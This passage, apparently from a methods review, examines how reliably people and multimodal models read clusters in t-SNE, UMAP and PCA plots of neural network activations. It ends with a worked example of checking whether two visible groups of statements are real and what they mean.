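Linear methods make it easy to project points that weren't used to choose the axes, because the axes stay fixed and the old points don't move. Adding points to a t-SNE plot changes the whole map. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021), which builds axes for individual image classes, mentions this as an advantage of principal components over t-SNE.

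### Plots that held up

Projections have also revealed structure that other tests confirmed. Marks and Tegmark's probes and interventions supported what their plots of true and false statements showed. Bolukbasi and colleagues explained their illusion partly with a UMAP plot in which sentences from their four data sets formed four distinct clusters. A linear classifier they trained on the full activations also told the data sets apart with high accuracy.

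Friedman and colleagues plotted the keys and queries of their bracket models along the first and third directions instead of the usual first two, and coloured them by how deeply each bracket was nested. The plot suggested that the model finds the right bracket by looking for the most recent one at the current depth, which resembles an algorithm that other researchers had already written by hand for the same task. The experiment with four directions supported the idea that a few directions contain most of what the model needs on familiar structures, and showed where this stops being true.

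Ning and colleagues' main finding is that a language model's attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) components produce outputs in different regions of the space. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP processes each token separately. The separation looks clear in their PCA plots partly because each point is an average over 128 texts for GPT-2 or 64 for LLaMA. Averaging over 64 independent texts makes random differences eight times smaller, so two groups whose centres are one standard deviation apart before averaging would appear eight standard deviations apart.

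The UMAP plots are more convincing on this point because they show individual outputs. In both models, attention and MLP outputs occupied distinct regions in every run, including those with outliers. Testing a classifier on held-out outputs would show how completely the two types of output separate.

The same paper shows GPT-2's activations tracing a helix as the position in the text advances. This can be checked directly because GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, and earlier researchers had found the helix by examining those vectors without running any text. LLaMA has no such vectors, and its plots instead show a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud. Ning and colleagues say they can't tell from the plots whether this comes from how LLaMA encodes position or from the growing amount of text each token can draw on.

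Using t-SNE plots, Hoyt and Owen found a division that nobody had built into the data. They ran held-out pictures of clothing through an image classifier and plotted the activations at successive layers. Up to layer 49, the pictures labelled "bag" formed two widely separated groups. A false split created by t-SNE would look the same, so they checked the pictures. One group showed bags with handles or straps well clear of the bag, and the other showed clutches and satchels with no strap or one close to the bag.

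By about layer 91 the two groups had joined, and by the last layers they seemed to have merged. Hoyt and Owen suggest that the network weakens or loses the distinction because its training never rewarded separating the two kinds of bag. This is plausible, but the merged groups are weaker evidence than the pictures were. In the last layers the network strongly separates all ten kinds of clothing, and a smaller difference between bags could survive without affecting which points are nearest neighbours. Training a classifier on the last layer's activations to distinguish the two kinds of bag would show whether the information is gone.

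## How far the reader experiments apply to model activations

The reader experiments used plots of documents, images, government tables and artificial blobs. Tests on activations are much rarer, so most conclusions about reading activation plots depend on how similar activations are to those other data.

### Tests on activation plots

The only known test of how people read projections of activations is informal. Draganov and Dohn (2023), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, list 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP to check what a neural network has learned. The usual assumption is that a network that tells its inputs apart will produce a plot with separate groups. Draganov and Dohn trained VGG11, an image classifier, on handwritten digits and plotted the activations of its last convolutional layer for four partly trained versions of the network. Three versions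 classified more than 90% of the digits correctly, and the fourth only 72%. When Draganov and Dohn showed the plots to coworkers, about half picked out the weak version.

Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, so these readers may have done better than chance, but Draganov and Dohn don't say how many people took part. By luck alone, at least five of ten people would be right about 8% of the time, and at least ten of 20 about 1% of the time. The question may also have been unfair, because VGG11 has further layers after the one plotted. The weak version may have separated the digits well at that layer and gone wrong later. Either way, the result is a reason not to judge a network by how neat its plot looks.

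*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) presents software for finding groups in activations without relying on a projection. It uses persistent homology, which tracks groups as a distance threshold rises from zero. Every point starts as its own group, and groups merge as the software links any two points closer than the threshold. A group that stays separate over a long range of thresholds has high persistence. Quadri and Rosen's model of how people count clusters works in much the same way, but uses density in the plot instead of distance in the full space.

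Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that these merges are the same as those in a single-linkage dendrogram. The software draws the dendrogram beside a heatmap, a grid whose colours show the distance between every pair of points. It also draws a diagram of how groups merge and a PCA plot with outlines around the groups it found in the full space.

Athreya and Rosen did not test these displays on readers. They interpreted the displays themselves in three applications: comparing layers, adding noise to the inputs and compressing the model. Their main example is a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, which they ran on 20 photographs from each class. The software found 159 groups in layer 9 and 33 in the last layer. Someone who counted groups in the last layer would get more than three times the number of classes, even though the classifier was right 96% of the time. Across ten samples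 of photographs, the count ranged from 18 to 52. Once the software hid the smallest groups, the count was 9 or 10 every time.

The software also needs the class labels to choose a threshold. It calculates purity, the share of photographs that belong to the most common class in their group, and homogeneity, the share that lie in the largest piece of their class. It then picks the threshold with the highest value of

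0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity

If every photograph is its own group, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 10/200, for a score of 0.715. If all 200 are in one group, purity is 0.1 and homogeneity is 1, for a score of 0.37. When the classes don't separate, the rule therefore tends to select thresholds that split the data into very small groups. In the first seven layers, the selected thresholds produced 194 to 199 groups from 200 photographs.

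This casts doubt on Athreya and Rosen's conclusion that the classes shatter and don't mix when the photographs are corrupted. Purity stayed above 0.9 while the number of groups rose from 33 to as many as 128, but the rule could produce this pattern even if the classes did mix.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a reader experiment, because people interpreted groups of activations from a model that had processed film reviews. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.59 for groups from an existing clustering method and 0.86 for groups from the paper's own method. But a program had already found the groups, and people apparently interpreted their contents without having to find the groups in a plot.

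### Multimodal models as readers

Researchers have run more formal tests of multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, though not on activation plots. *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)* (Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) used more than 18,000 artificial scatterplots. OpenAI models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could count clusters with over 90% accuracy, especially when the prompt included examples. When the models had to locate the clusters, precision and recall were mostly near or below 50%. So a model can count clusters correctly without locating them accurately. Newer models are probably better at both tasks.

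In *Can a Vision-Language Model Tune Clustering In Context?*, Ranatunga, Goulart and Papalexakis (2026) showed Qwen3.5-27B pairs of plots of artificial data that a clustering algorithm had divided into groups. When the data had a few clusters, even overlapping ones, the model almost always chose the grouping with the higher silhouette score. It did considerably worse with many small clusters or pure noise. But the silhouette score is a poor standard for noise, because noise has no correct grouping.

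In their last experiment, Ranatunga and colleagues let the model choose the number of clusters. For noise it could choose any number from 2 to 10, so it could not answer that there was only one group. An analyst who gives a model plots of activations and the same options will get at least two clusters back, even if the data have none.

*Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores t-SNE and UMAP plots of kidney cells and refines them. Searching through settings makes a false split more likely to reach publication, and this system automates that search. The risk is lower if the score also compares the plot with the original data.

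### How activations differ from the experimental data

The data in the reader experiments mostly had between 4 and about 200 dimensions, while a language model's activations have thousands. If the extra dimensions contain only noise, they make clusters harder to find. Suppose n points come from two round clouds of equal size in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and a distance of Δ between the centres. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the first principal component is informative about the line between the centres only if, roughly,

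Δ > 2(d/n)^(1/4)

With 1,000 points, the centres must be at least 0.9 apart in 50 dimensions and 2.8 apart in 4,096. The separation that guarantees a good t-SNE plot also grows with about the fourth root of the number of dimensions. More dimensions should therefore make readers less accurate, mainly because they will miss clusters.

But extra dimensions can also contain information about the clusters. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle, 2020) found in simulations that many small differences can add up to a clear separation. For example, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in each of 4,096 independent coordinates puts two cluster centres 6.4 standard deviations apart. Activations also tend to vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so the gap in dimensionality between them and the experimental data is smaller than the difference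 in coordinate counts.

Colour can make readers more or less accurate. Most of the cluster-finding experiments used dots of a single colour, but papers on activations usually colour the dots by label. Colouring by label can help readers see a difference between groups even when there is no gap between them, like the difference Vicidomini found between true and false statements.

Colouring points by label probably makes readers count clusters less accurately, because it suggests where the groups should be and distracts them from groups that cut across the labels. It can also make the clusters seem to confirm the labels. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes a US genome study that published a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. Critics objected that the plot's well-defined clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

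The difference in structure probably matters most. In the experiments, each point usually belonged to one cluster, but a language model can represent many features of a text at once, such as its language, topic and tense. Suppose a model represents five independent yes-or-no features, each as a large shift along its own direction. The activations then form 32 clusters, one for each combination. If two of the shifts are much larger than the rest, a PCA plot will show four groups, each containing eight clusters, so someone who reads the plot correctly will still count four clusters instead of 32.

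Other features vary by degree, such as how positive a film review is. These may form no clusters, but t-SNE can split a continuous range into apparent clusters. We should therefore expect readers to miss more clusters and see more false ones than in the experiments.

Most participants in the experiments were outsiders, whereas researchers who publish a paper on activations know their data and usually have a hypothesis. Knowing the data should make them more accurate, because they can look up which inputs form a group, as Hoyt and Owen did with pictures of bags. But they also know which groups they hope to see and can choose the plot that shows them, which should make them less accurate. People who read the finished paper are worse off than both the participants and the researchers, because they see only the chosen plot and usually can't look up the points.

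Experimenters compared readings with class labels or planted clusters, but researchers who plot activations usually want to know what the model represents or uses. Someone could describe a plot correctly and still be wrong about what the network uses, as with Lampinen and colleagues' small network. Claims about a model are therefore likely to be less accurate than claims about the points, even with the same reader and plot.

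### Which findings carry over

Findings that depend only on the picture should carry over to model activations. Readers will disagree about how to count two touching groups when the dots represent sentences, just as they do when the dots represent olive oils, and they will probably undercount groups in a crowded plot. Findings that follow from how a projection method works should also hold. For example, t-SNE will tend to even out differences in density, and PCA can't create a gap that the data lack.

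The rankings of methods are less likely to hold for activations. t-SNE and UMAP did best in Xia and colleagues' outlining experiment, but that experiment used tuned settings and data with visible classes. Lakshika's results depended on the shapes of the clusters. Activations also add complications, such as a few very large coordinates that can dominate a PCA plot.

We also can't apply the accuracy percentages from these experiments to activations, because they don't measure how often visible groups are real. Suppose 20% of activation data sets contain two clusters, and a method shows two groups for 90% of these and for 30% of the rest. Out of 100 plots, one per data set, 18 will show two real groups and 24 will show two false ones, so only 43% of the plots with two groups (18 of 42) are correct. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for activations.

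Researchers could measure how accurately people read cluster counts from plots of model activations. They could train small networks on tasks with known features, as Lampinen and colleagues did, and mix plots of the networks' activations with plots of structureless data. Readers would then estimate how many clusters the data behind each plot contain.

*Does visualization help AI understand data?* (2025) tested AI systems on data sets with two to five clusters, but sometimes gave them a deliberately wrong plot that showed only one. A similar test with people could show whether they trust a plot of model activations over other evidence about the same activations.

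### Checking a plot with two groups

In the meantime, researchers can check individual plots. In an invented example, a researcher runs 400 statements, half of them true, through a language model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. A UMAP plot of the activations shows two clear groups of 200 statements. The left group contains 150 true statements and the right group 50, so the researcher suspects that the model separates statements by truth.

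Shuffling the labels many times is a quick way to check whether the match between the groups and the labels is a coincidence. UMAP doesn't use the labels, so the dots stay in place and only their colours change. After a shuffle, the left group typically contains between 95 and 105 true statements. A count of 150 is far outside that range, so the match is not a coincidence. But shuffling doesn't test whether the gap between the groups is real. A researcher who used the labels to choose an axis would have to choose it again after each shuffle, because an axis chosen this way can separate even random labels.

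To test the gap, the researcher needs data with the same spread but no clusters:

1. Run PCA on the activations and record the variance along each component.
2. Draw 400 points from a single bell-shaped cloud with those variances.
3. Plot them with the same UMAP settings.
4. Repeat the last two steps until there are 19 structureless plots.
5. Mix in the real plot, without colours, and ask a colleague who hasn't seen it to pick the odd one out.

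A guess would be right one time in 20. If the colleague picks the real plot immediately, the gap is unlikely to come from the settings or the overall spread alone. It could still come from something other than clusters, such as a few extreme coordinates or a curved gradient, since the artificial data have neither.

Next, the researcher runs UMAP 50 times with different random starts, leaving out a tenth of the statements each time. After aligning the plots, they can draw an ellipse around most of each statement's positions, which is one of the displays that *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* proposes. If every run shows two groups but ten statements have long ellipses that reach across the gap, then the groups don't depend on the random start, but it's uncertain which group those ten statements belong to. False structure can be just as stable across runs, so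 a new set of statements would be a stronger test.

The researcher can also examine the neighbour links that UMAP computes before it places any points. Chau, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* that analysts should keep these links, which they usually ignore once they have the plot. In one example, UMAP drew a sparse cluster and a dense one at similar sizes, but the distances between neighbours in the original data showed which was denser. Chau and colleagues also used the links to rank points in two image datasets by how central they were. The rankings changed little when the number of neighbours varied from 5 to 100, with an average correlation of about 0.95.

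With 15 neighbours each, the 400 statements have 6,000 links. The researcher took the two groups from a plot that UMAP built from these links, so even in structureless data, fewer links would cross between the groups than the roughly half expected from a random division. For a fair comparison, the researcher can divide each of the 19 artificial data sets at the widest gap in its own plot. If 60 links cross between the groups in the real data, compared with 700 to 1,300 in the artificial data, that is strong evidence that the two groups exist in the activations.

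The share of links that stay within a group is a simple version of the precision score in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*. The paper's other score, recall, would be low here even for perfect clusters, because each statement is linked to at most 30 others on average, counting incoming links, while its group has 199 other members.

A clustering algorithm could also be run on the original activations, but failing to find clusters would be weak evidence that there are none. In Dalmaijer and colleagues' simulations, 20 points per cluster were enough when the centres were about 4 standard deviations apart. With less separation, common algorithms often missed the clusters even when there were more points. Fuzzy clustering, which lets a point belong partly to several clusters, still worked at a separation of about 3 standard deviations.

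A single-linkage dendrogram can also mislead, because outliers often join last and the longest branch may separate one unusual statement from the other 399. Athreya and Rosen found that their dendrogram and heatmap became hard to read beyond about 500 points.

None of these checks shows what the two groups mean, so the researcher reads the statements. Every statement in the right group contains the word "not", and no statement in the left group does. The groups matched the truth labels only because negation appeared more often in false statements than in true ones in this data set. Shuffling the labels could not have exposed this, because negation and falsehood really were associated in the data.

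The activations may still contain information about truth that the plot doesn't show. The researcher trains a linear probe on 300 statements and tests it on the other 100, keeping all versions of the same fact in the same set. The probe gets 90% right. Guessing from the word "not" would get about 75% right, so the probe is probably using more than the presence of that word.

For a harder test, the researcher trains a new probe only on statements without "not" and tests it on statements with "not". If the probe classifies 80% of the true statements and 80% of the false ones correctly, where guessing would average 50%, its direction can't depend on negation alone. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

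To test whether the model uses this direction, the researcher asks it whether each statement is true and shifts its activations as it answers. Suppose a shift along the probe's direction changes 60% of the answers, a shift along the line between the centres of the two visible groups changes 5%, and shifts in random directions, as large as the one along the probe's direction, change 3%. The probe's direction would then affect the model's answers about truth, while the difference that stood out in the plot would have almost no effect.

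Large shifts can produce activations that never occur naturally, so the researcher should also try removing the probe's direction from the activations to see whether the answers get worse. If they do, the researcher can base the claim about truth on the probe and the interventions, and describe the plot as showing negation.
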